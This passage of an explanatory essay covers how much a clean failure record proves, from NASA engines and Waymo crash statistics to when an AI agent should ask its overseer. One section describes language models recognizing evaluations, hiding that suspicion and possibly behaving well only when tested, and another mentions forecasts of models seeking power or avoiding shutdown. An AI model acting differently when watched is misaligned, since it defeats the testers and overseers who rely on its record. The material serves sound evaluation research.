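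Choosing among units has the same effect as choosing among attempts. NASA's original rule was to certify an engine if two samples had each run for twice the required time without failing. Feynman asked what would happen if a third sample, and several others, failed early. The two long-lived engines might be unusual and the short lives more typical. When someone objected to the limit of 1,375 seconds for turbine blades, they were told that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack. Two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them.

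Failures can also remove a record altogether. If 500 companies each gave an agent the same command with a p of 0.3%, and each shut its agent down after the first loss, about 25 agents would still be working after 1,000 runs apiece. A survey of working agents would find only spotless records whatever p was, so those records are no evidence about p. The survey would miss the number of agents that started, which can be known only by registering every agent at the beginning and following up the ones that disappear.

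### Agents that can tell they are being tested

Language models can often recognize a test, a problem that engineers who test reactor software don't have. A test server may have no users logged in, files full of dummy text and a name like "sandbox-02". An agent that notices these things might be more careful there than on a real server, or less careful if it concludes that nothing it deletes matters.

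Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model questions such as whether a transcript came from a benchmark or a live setting. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real exchange. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. Needham and colleagues (2025) had found scores as high as 0.95 for agentic tasks on an earlier benchmark.

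These scores show what models can do when someone asks them outright. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Other work examines the models' internal activity instead of asking them questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading this activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

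Models don't always say when they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarizes Anthropic's figures for its Mythos Preview model. In 6.5% of the turns in a behavioral audit, the model's internal activity suggested that it suspected a test, but its output did not. It voiced suspicion in only 1.1% of turns. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the later Mythos 5 model also had significant rates of awareness that it didn't always put into words. An overseer who searched the clean-up agent's reasoning for the word "test" would therefore miss most of the cases in which the agent suspected one.

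It is less clear whether this awareness changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked that they were being tested. Anthropic likewise found only modest effects on the behavior of Claude Opus 4.8, though it called the trend worth watching. But when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic's innocent explanation, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, is that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case the model would also do this in real use. Thezvi replied that this should not be hard to check.

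A clean test record can't rule out that a model behaves well only when it is being tested, though the evidence so far doesn't show that current models do this. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

More tests of the same kind add little, because the model can recognize the new ones by the same signs. According to Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils deployment simulation to predict AI risks*, GPT-5.2 recognized OpenAI's existing evaluations as tests with a probability of 99.72%. A model that recognized tests equally well, behaved perfectly whenever it did, and failed whenever it didn't would have a 6% chance of passing 1,000 such tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 clean results would not rule out this model, although it would fail almost constantly in real use. Another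 1,000 tests would include about three that it didn't recognize.

Tests that simulate real deployment can do much better. In OpenAI's simulations, the share that GPT-5.2 recognized as tests fell to 5.12%, close to the 5.38% of ordinary user inputs that it mistook for tests. At that rate, about 950 of 1,000 tests would go unrecognized and so count, and the ceiling on the imagined model's failure rate would be 0.32%.

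Building realistic tests is still difficult. Li and colleagues examined an earlier technique that takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has another model write a new one. Even after the researchers replaced several messages, the style of the model that wrote the rest still influenced whether judges took the conversation for a test. A test that closely imitates ordinary use will also contain dangerous situations about as rarely as ordinary use does, so testers also need to search for failures deliberately. In September 2026, OpenAI added to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

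## What if the tolerable failure rate is too low to show by experience?

Even a record with none of these defects can be too short. For some actions, the tolerable failure rate is so low that no feasible number of trials could confirm that the action meets it. People then have to rely on other evidence, and each kind adds its own assumption.

### How long the wait would be

Aviation regulators generally expect a system failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours without such a failure. Running day and night, a single unit would take about 340,000 years to accumulate those hours, and a thousand units would take about 340 years.

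Suppose the operator of the clean-up command can tolerate one destroyed customer database in 10 million runs. At 100 runs a day, the 30 million clean runs needed would take about 820 years. A software company whose customers ran the command a million times a day could finish in a month, but if the command only just met the limit, those customers could expect to lose about three databases. More runs per day shorten the test without reducing the expected losses at the limit, because the test always needs enough runs for about three failures at that rate.

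Two papers made this argument about software in 1993. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the first, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, concluded that some systems have to be so reliable that failure-free operation alone could never give enough confidence in them. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining all the evidence, including good engineering practice and the rate at which failures decline as engineers fix faults, would help, but not enough.

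Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in the second paper and criticized a popular way around the problem. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one version can work when another fails. If two versions each fail once in 30,000 hours, independently of each other, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 900 million hours. It is feasible to test each version enough to show the 30,000-hour rate. But Butler and Finelli objected that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence when the claimed failure rate is so low.

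### The 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the arithmetic to driverless cars. Crashes on US roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's driverless car project, which later became Waymo, then had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

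This was the best case, because it assumed that nobody died. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years to drive. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to show that driverless cars injure no more people than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and would need other methods.

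Derek Jones (2025) quotes Strigini's defense of this conclusion in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Strigini did not know whether the RAND researchers had chosen their numbers to support the conclusion, but he thought it was right for anyone whose only evidence is the distance a car has driven without an accident.

### What prior evidence can save

Zhao and colleagues reworked RAND's example using conservative Bayesian inference. Before road testing, their assessor has a confidence of θ that the car causes at most ε deaths per mile, where ε is a hundredth of the human rate. The assessor also believes that no car can do better than one death in 10^15 miles, since tires and engines sometimes fail.

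If nobody dies, the worst case puts all of the confidence exactly at ε and all of the doubt just above the limit, p, that the assessor wants to support. The number of miles needed to reach a confidence of c is then

n ≈ ln[c/(1 − c) × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

The table shows the result for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues report the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the formula.

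| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs almost exactly RAND's distance, while one who starts with 95% needs no test driving and relies entirely on the prior.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong prior confidence could come from a simple safety monitor that stops the car. Such a monitor might not need machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods. But it would have to detect danger in time, which may be the hardest part to do without machine learning, because the monitor has to recognize a pedestrian before it can stop the car.

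Strong prior confidence also makes a death weaken the case for safety much more. After one death, under the method of Zhao and colleagues, the assessor who started at 90% needs about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million for one who started with a uniform prior. The worst case after a death is that the 90% was assigned to cars with one death in 10^15 miles. A death would be almost impossible for such cars, so seeing one is strong evidence that the cars are not that safe.

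The savings can disappear when the car moves to a new city. Suppose it has driven 69 million miles without a death in the first city. If the assessor is 99% confident that the car is at least as safe in the second city, the car needs about 19 million more miles there. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, far more than the first city required. The second city can require more because the assessor stated a direct belief about safety in the first city but only a comparison for the second.

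### What driverless taxis have shown so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation. Waymo counts its cars' crashes in five US metropolitan areas, whoever was at fault, and compares them with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. It reports 55 fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, a 95% reduction. This implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

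Three crashes in that distance give a 95% ceiling of 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. The count could rise, because Waymo leaves out cases for which it has not yet obtained a police report. But even with twice as many crashes, the ceiling would be well below the human rate.

The figures for individual cities need to be read more carefully. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in three cities, meaning it recorded none there.

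| City | Driverless miles | 95% ceiling per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.142 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.348 | 0.22 |

In Atlanta, the ceiling is higher than the human rate, so the clean record there can't show an improvement. Human drivers covering the same distance would have about a 15% chance of avoiding serious crashes.

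The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries and, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. The record includes at least one death. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's taxis in Phoenix, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where an oncoming car struck and killed them.

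Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong, but RAND's benchmark includes deaths regardless of blame. One death in 271.3 million miles gives a ceiling of 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the national rate of 1.09. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads, and because it counts a death in a two-car collision once, although the death would appear in both cars' records. Still, Waymo's mileage can't yet show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

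RAND's calculation also assumes that the cars and their surroundings stay the same. Waymo had reported 220.6 million miles by the end of March 2026, so its cars drove nearly a fifth of the total in the next three months. At that pace, a new version of the software would take about 16 months to cover 275 million miles and more than 40 years to cover 8.8 billion. The pace is much faster than RAND expected, but Waymo reached it by carrying paying passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what a company could show before release.

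Independent researchers have confirmed part of the improvement. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research institute of US car insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic adds that injury crashes were 81% less frequent, but that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers'.

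Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, warning that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. It also reports the objection that the human drivers in the comparison include distracted people in old cars, so the results may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This matters for deciding what made the roads safer, but not whether a Waymo car is safer than the average car it might replace.

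### Using milder failures to predict worse ones

Near misses can help to estimate how often the clean-up command will lose data, and injuries might similarly help to estimate how often driverless cars will kill someone. In RAND's figures, human drivers cause about one death for every 71 reported injuries. If driverless cars had the same ratio, their injury record would already give a fairly good estimate of their death rate.

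But Waymo's crashes differ from those of human drivers. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes therefore make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. They tend to be less deadly than crashes at intersections, so the human ratio probably overstates Waymo's deaths from familiar kinds of crash. But the ratio can't account for a new kind of failure that hurts few people until it kills several at once.

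The clean-up agent's near misses present a similar difficulty. In 1,000 runs, the agent tried eight times to delete files that another program had open. To support a limit of one loss in 10 million runs, the operator would have to know that no more than one such near miss in 80,000 becomes a loss. Eight near misses are too few to establish that, so the operator still has to measure a very small probability.

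Trends in near misses can mislead too. Companies that test driverless cars record how often a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues find forecasts of these takeovers useful for planning tests, but oppose using them directly to judge safety. Fewer takeovers could mean that the car has improved, or that the human driver trusts it more.

Near misses are more useful for finding problems than for estimating very low failure rates. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Federal data listed no Waymo crashes related to freeway construction in Phoenix, so the crash record there would have given no reason to stop.

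### Looking for failures deliberately

An operator can also test the situations in which failures seem most likely. Suppose one disk in 1,000 has live data in a folder called "temp", and the clean-up command is dangerous only on those disks. If the operator runs it 30,000 times on copies of such disks without a loss, the ceiling on the failure rate for those disks is 1 in 10,000. Across all disks, the ceiling is 1 in 10 million. Establishing that from ordinary runs would take 30 million of them without a loss.

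This calculation is valid only if the operator knows how common the dangerous disks are and the command is safe on all the others. If the command also destroys a database once in 100,000 runs on disks that look harmless, the true failure rate is at least 100 times the calculated ceiling.

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind automated this approach in the 2018 paper *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They tested learning agents that drove simulated cars or controlled simulated humanoid bodies and failed so rarely that random testing could miss their failures entirely. Earlier, weaker versions of the agents failed more often, so the researchers trained a program on those failures to predict which situations were dangerous. They then tested the final agents mostly in those situations and adjusted the results to account for this selection.

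This method found failures and estimated their rates many times faster than random testing did. The correction keeps the estimate accurate on average as long as every situation has some chance of being selected. But the method saves time only if the final agent fails in situations like those where earlier agents failed. If it has a new weakness in situations that the program rates as safe, a test of practical length will probably miss it.

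Testers can search for failures without estimating how common they are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that these testers may find a failure so contrived that it would never occur in use, or may find nothing because they looked in the wrong place.

### Forecasting from the riskiest cases

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, propose using information that a count of failures leaves out. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so a request that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful one later. The researchers measure the probability of a harmful answer for each request in a test, then use the highest of those probabilities to forecast the highest probability among many more requests.

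For example, suppose an operator measures how likely the clean-up agent's model is to choose a wrongful deletion in each of 1,000 situations the agent has faced. The operator can do this without deleting anything, by using the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. The riskiest situation in a typical batch of 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a wrongful deletion, while the riskiest of all 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

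Let Q(n) be the probability that only about one situation in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest requests. This means that −ln Q shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. In the example it falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and continuing the pattern gives the last two rows of this table.

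| Situations | Chance of a wrongful deletion in the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |

All 1,000 runs could easily have been clean, yet the forecast warns of much riskier situations that the agent has not met.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a particular harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 new requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

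Still, forecasts differed from the true value by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000. Most of these errors probably concerned tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests in the sample. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

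Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts were fairly accurate, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and it might behave differently when it can act freely. In all the experiments, the larger set of requests came from the same source as the test sample and was at most 1,000 times bigger. The forecasts therefore weren't tested against users who change their requests to defeat the model. For the clean-up agent, a sample collected in the middle of a quarter would not include the files that accountants leave in temporary folders at the end of the quarter.

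### Is an untested assumption any better?

Butler and Finelli's objection extends to all of these methods. Critics can argue that each one replaces an untestable failure rate with an untestable assumption.

Suppose the clean-up command wrongly deletes a database once in 3,000 runs, and the backup system fails to copy one database in 3,000. If the two mistakes are independent, a database is permanently lost about once in 9 million runs. But the backup system might skip folders called "temp" for the same reason that the command deletes them. If a tenth of the command's mistakes involve such folders, a permanent loss happens about once in 30,000 runs.

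Defenders of these methods can reply that an assumption is often easier to check than the failure rate. The operator could run the command on copies of disks, collect its mistakes, and check whether the backup system had copied each deleted database. If a tenth of the mistakes had no backup, a sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one without a backup. Collecting 29 mistakes would take about 87,000 runs, which is feasible on copies.

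Fully confirming the assumption is much harder. To show that the backup system misses no more than one of these databases in 3,000, the operator would need to see about 9,000 of the command's mistakes. That would take 27 million runs, as many as testing the rate of permanent losses directly. So Butler and Finelli were right that experiments alone can't establish independence, but much shorter experiments can expose a badly wrong assumption. The operator could also read the backup system's list of excluded folders, which might settle the question about "temp" in a few minutes.

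The reply works best when people can inspect the mechanism behind an assumption, as with file permissions or a backup list. It is weaker for the ratio of deaths to injuries, which can change with the car or the road. Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts up to 1,000 times the size of the test, but a forecast for a million times as many requests is right only if the pattern continues well beyond that range.

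An operator can allow for the chance that an assumption is wrong. Suppose that, before any runs, the operator is 99% confident from the clean-up command's design that it fails no more than once in a billion runs. Under the conservative method described earlier, the chance of failure on the first run could still be as high as 1%. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the worst-case chance of failure on the next run falls to about 1 in 270,000, and after 100,000 it falls to about 1 in 26 million. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the 1% doubt about the design.

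## When should an agent act alone, and when should it ask?

An agent that asks its overseer before every action does little harm but saves the overseer little work. Whether it can stop asking depends on how likely the action is to fail, how large the loss would be, and how much time and effort a question takes.

### Comparing the risk with the cost of a question

Suppose that the overseer always recognizes a harmful clean-up and stops it. Asking then has a fixed cost and removes the risk, so the agent does better on average by acting alone when

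chance of failure × loss < cost of asking

Suppose a question takes $5 of an engineer's time, and destroying a needed database would cost $50,000, which is 10,000 times as much. The agent should act alone once the chance that the next run fails is below 1 in 10,000. Under a uniform prior, that chance is 1/(n + 2) after n clean runs, by the rule of succession, so the agent needs about 10,000 clean runs. After only 1,000, it should keep asking when a run could destroy such a database, but it can act alone on disks where the worst possible loss is below about $5,000.

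If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the loss is R times the cost of asking, the agent needs more than

a × R − a − b

clean runs. When R is large, nearly everything depends on a, the part of the prior that clean runs never change. The table applies several of the earlier priors and methods to a loss of 10,000 times the cost of asking.

| Starting belief or method | Clean runs needed before acting alone |
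|---|---|
| Uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) | about 10,000 |
| Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | about 5,000 |
| Informed prior, Beta(1, 999) | about 9,000 |
| Skeptical prior, Beta(1.36, 135) | about 13,500 |
| 50% sure the command is faultless, uniform otherwise | about 100 |
| 50% sure the command is faultless, worst case otherwise | about 2,800 |
| 90% sure that p is at most 1 in 2,000, worst case otherwise | never |
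| 95% upper bound on p in place of the mean | about 30,000 |

Only 100 runs are needed because the chance of failure on the next run is 1/(n + 2)², which falls quickly as n grows. That formula depends on the uniform distribution, which assumes that most faulty commands fail often. An operator who can defend the 50% belief but not that assumption needs about 2,800 runs. The "never" row reflects the conservative method's floor of 1 in 2,000, which is too high for this loss however long the record.

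Using the upper bound instead of the mean triples the wait before the agent can act alone, as would tripling the loss. The mean is still right for a single decision, and an operator who is especially worried about the loss can enter a larger value for it in the rule. The bound makes more sense when nobody can justify a prior, or when one threshold has to cover thousands of commands.

Real overseers also miss some harmful runs. If an overseer would catch only half of them, asking prevents only half of the expected loss, and the agent should act alone after about 5,000 clean runs. An agent should ask a careless overseer less often, although improving the overseer's checks may be a better response.

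### Gaining experience without suffering the losses

An agent that acts alone to build up a safety record risks causing the failure that the record is supposed to rule out. If each unsupervised run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying a database, then 10,000 runs have a 63% chance of destroying at least one.

An overseer with a veto can gather evidence about an agent's choices before they cause damage. The agent lists the files it intends to delete, and the overseer reads the list before the agent deletes anything. If the list is harmful, the overseer vetoes it and the database is not lost. Under the uniform prior, the number of checks needed is the cost of a lost database divided by the cost of a check, so the checks always cost as much in total as one lost database. If a check costs $5 and a lost database costs $50,000, the overseer needs 10,000 checks, which also cost $50,000.

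These runs count as evidence about the agent only if the log records what the agent proposed as well as what happened. Suppose the overseer vetoes 3 of 1,000 lists and no file is lost. Based on outcomes alone, the 95% ceiling on p is 0.30%, which applies to the agent and the overseer together. Without the overseer, the agent would have failed three times, so its own ceiling is 0.78%, and under the uniform prior it would need about 40,000 runs before it could act alone.

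Running the command on copies of disks also avoids the damage, but a holding area is often better because the agent works on real disks and the operator can still restore any file. With copies, a holding area or a veto, the operator has to assume that the agent would behave the same way if nobody could reverse its mistakes.

### Learning from a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that an agent that learns only by trying things cannot predict whether an action with no record will be wonderful or disastrous. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake.

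Their model drops that assumption. In each round the agent sees a situation, then either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who reveals what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these chances over all rounds is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's "regret" is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

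The agent never observes how safe an action was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so a thousand uneventful clean-ups would teach it nothing. To use the answers more than once, it relies on "local generalization", the assumption that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, if the mentor's action for situation x′ is used in situation x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's own action for x by at most

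K × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant K.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks in a share of rounds approaching zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so learning the answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the next. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and K = 1, for example, the agent has to guess in at least nine-tenths of the rounds and guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong guess has an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but over 450,000 wrong guesses, the chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 77,000.

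The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues give two alternative conditions:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which means that even an adversary choosing the situations could force only a limited number of mistakes on an ideal learner.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, which limits how many situations it can label in every possible combination, and the situations are not too concentrated on particular points.

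A rule such as "delete files older than a certain age" fails the first condition, because an adversary can keep choosing ages between the last two answers. The rule meets the second condition if file ages are reasonably spread out.

Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking the mentor both approach zero under either condition. It assigns a weight to each candidate policy and reduces the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It asks the mentor at random now and then, and also whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take.

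The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If k numbers describe each situation and T is the number of rounds, the bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4k + 2)), and the bound on regret as T^(−1/(2k + 1)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, with one number and a million rounds the bounds are 10% and 1%. With ten numbers and the same million rounds, they are 72% and 52%, and the first bound would take 10^42 rounds to reach 10%. An agent might do much better, since these are only upper limits.

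Local generalization is also doubtful for the clean-up command. Two teams' disks can look almost identical even though one team keeps live data in "temp". Plaut and colleagues require only that such disks be far apart under some description of the situations, but in practice the agent needs a way to detect the difference. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because they show that without one the agent might have to match the mentor in every round, which is impossible even under their second condition.

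The guarantee also compares the agent only with its mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor is careless. And an agent could satisfy it by doing nothing, if that was the mentor's safest advice. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach to agents that must also earn reward in an environment their actions can permanently change. They prove that regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the time available, so the average of each per step approaches zero.

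### Planning for the worst plausible world

In a different approach, the agent learns from its own experience but does not rely on its best guess alone. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that keeps a large set of world models that predict the results of its actions, and uses Bayes' theorem to update their probabilities. The agent takes models in order, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 95%. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward under any of those models and picks the plan for which this is highest.

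Suppose the clean-up agent is about to work on a new kind of server. It gives a 90% probability to a world where the command is harmless there, 7% to one where it destroys a database once in 1,000 runs, and 3% to one where it destroys a database every time. At the 95% level, the agent considers the first two worlds and plans as if the risk were 1 in 1,000. At 98%, it also considers the third and plans as if the command were certain to destroy a database.

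A pessimistic agent can therefore be less cautious than one that averages over every world. At the 95% level, it ignores the third world when planning. The simple rule would count that world as an expected loss of $1,500, far more than the $5 cost of a question.

Since pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, Cohen and Hutter also give it a mentor. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and estimates how well the mentor would do in that world. If this estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor, who chooses the action. The agent also defers if its worst-case value is zero.

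Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring approaches zero. They also prove that, for any event in a broad class, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that it never causes that event for the first time, with a probability as close to 1 as they like. The designers don't have to be able to define the event, which is useful for a clean-up agent because nobody can list every way of losing data.

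The mentor may still cause the event first, after which it is no longer unprecedented. The proofs also assume that the true world is among the agent's models. An agent that considers every computable world easily satisfies this assumption, but no real computer could do its calculations. Cohen and Hutter suggest that practical approximations may keep the guarantees, but do not prove it.

They also warn against relying on a mentor to intervene. A mentor who would never cause a complicated disaster by accident might not recognize the steps that lead to it. For example, an overseer reading the clean-up agent's lists could approve ten deletions that are each harmless alone but together remove every copy of a backup.

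### Counting where each action leads

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to keep an agent safe while it learns, without the agent having to ask anyone. The agent counts how often each action in each state has led to each possible next state. It turns these counts into beliefs about the transition probabilities using a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes.

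The agent then works backwards from nearby unsafe states to estimate its risk of entering one within the next few steps, assuming that it chooses the safest actions after the first. It also estimates the variance of that risk, which is large when the counts are small. Finally, Cantelli's inequality turns the mean and variance into a level that the risk is unlikely to exceed. For a quantity with variance V, the probability of exceeding its mean by t or more is at most

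V / (V + t²)

With only two outcomes and one step, the method reduces to a beta prior on p, the probability of failure. Starting from the uniform prior, 1,000 runs without a failure give p a mean of 0.10% and a standard deviation of almost the same size. Cantelli's inequality then gives 95% confidence that p is below 0.53%, compared with 0.30% from the full beta distribution. Cantelli's bound is looser because it has to hold for every distribution with that mean and variance.

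Mitta and colleagues use the variance because an agent that considers only average risk may prefer an action it knows little about. Suppose a second command has the same mean risk of 0.10%, but its record contains about a million runs and 1,000 failures, so its Cantelli bound is 0.11%. For a single run, the two commands have the same expected loss. But the agent can learn much more by asking about the less familiar command, which may justify asking even when the simple rule wouldn't require it.

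The method assumes that the agent can recognize every unsafe state within a few steps. A robot can often see a staircase, but the clean-up agent usually can't tell that a folder matters until someone misses it. Mitta and colleagues also use a linear approximation for the variance, so the confidence level is approximate too. But their method doesn't need an available expert, and they criticize an earlier method for assuming that nearby states are similarly safe, a criticism that is also relevant to local generalization.

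### Can language models judge their own chance of failure?

An agent built on a language model could skip the formal methods and ask whenever its confidence is low. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, 2026) tested whether such confidence is reliable. Three models attempted 100 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. A second agent running on the same model then inspected each result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

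| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Looking at the finished work did not help the agents tell good results from bad. For all three models, estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterward, though the differences could be due to chance. In one case, an agent gave a task a 45% chance of success because it depended on an obscure setting. After seeing a plausible solution, a reviewing agent put the chance at 82%, but the solution failed.

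Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the average gap between estimated and actual success from 42 to 30 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The instruction only lowered all of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about the same amount. For the other two models, estimates seemed to fall further when the solution was wrong, but the sample was too small to be sure.

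Across all methods, 62% of estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, whereas only 11% of estimates for successful tasks put it below 30%. Taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the work also improved calibration. It would therefore be reasonable for the clean-up agent to ask extra questions when it has doubts, but not to skip a question justified by the record because it feels confident.

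Models estimate their chances of success better when they can consult their past results. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, a model finds the 50 past attempts most similar to the current one, including in how confident it was, and checks how many succeeded. It then rereads the lessons it noted from those attempts, makes a second estimate, and averages the two. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, this method had a 0.86 chance on average of rating a random success above a random failure, compared with 0.72 for ordinary stated confidence.

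For one model, this score rose from 0.63 to 0.81 as the record grew from 100 attempts to the full set of several hundred. Skipping the 10% of tasks with the lowest confidence raised another model's success rate from 80.5% to 89.2%. But an outside judge has to grade the attempts. When the models graded their own, the estimates were worse than with no grades, because the models marked their most confident failures as successes. An independent AI judge that was right 91% of the time preserved most of the benefit.

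Fifty attempts are far too few to estimate the risk of a rare failure. Even if all 50 of the most similar clean-ups went well, the upper confidence bound on the failure probability p is still 5.8%. The clean-up agent would need a record of many more similar clean-ups before this method could distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000.

Training can also improve a model's estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model to state, at every step of a household task in a text-based simulator, how likely it was to succeed in the end. If c is the stated probability and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward was

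1 − (c − Y)²

A model gets the highest average reward under this formula when its stated chance of success matches the true one. Hathidara also rewarded the model for not drifting toward extreme or uniform answers.

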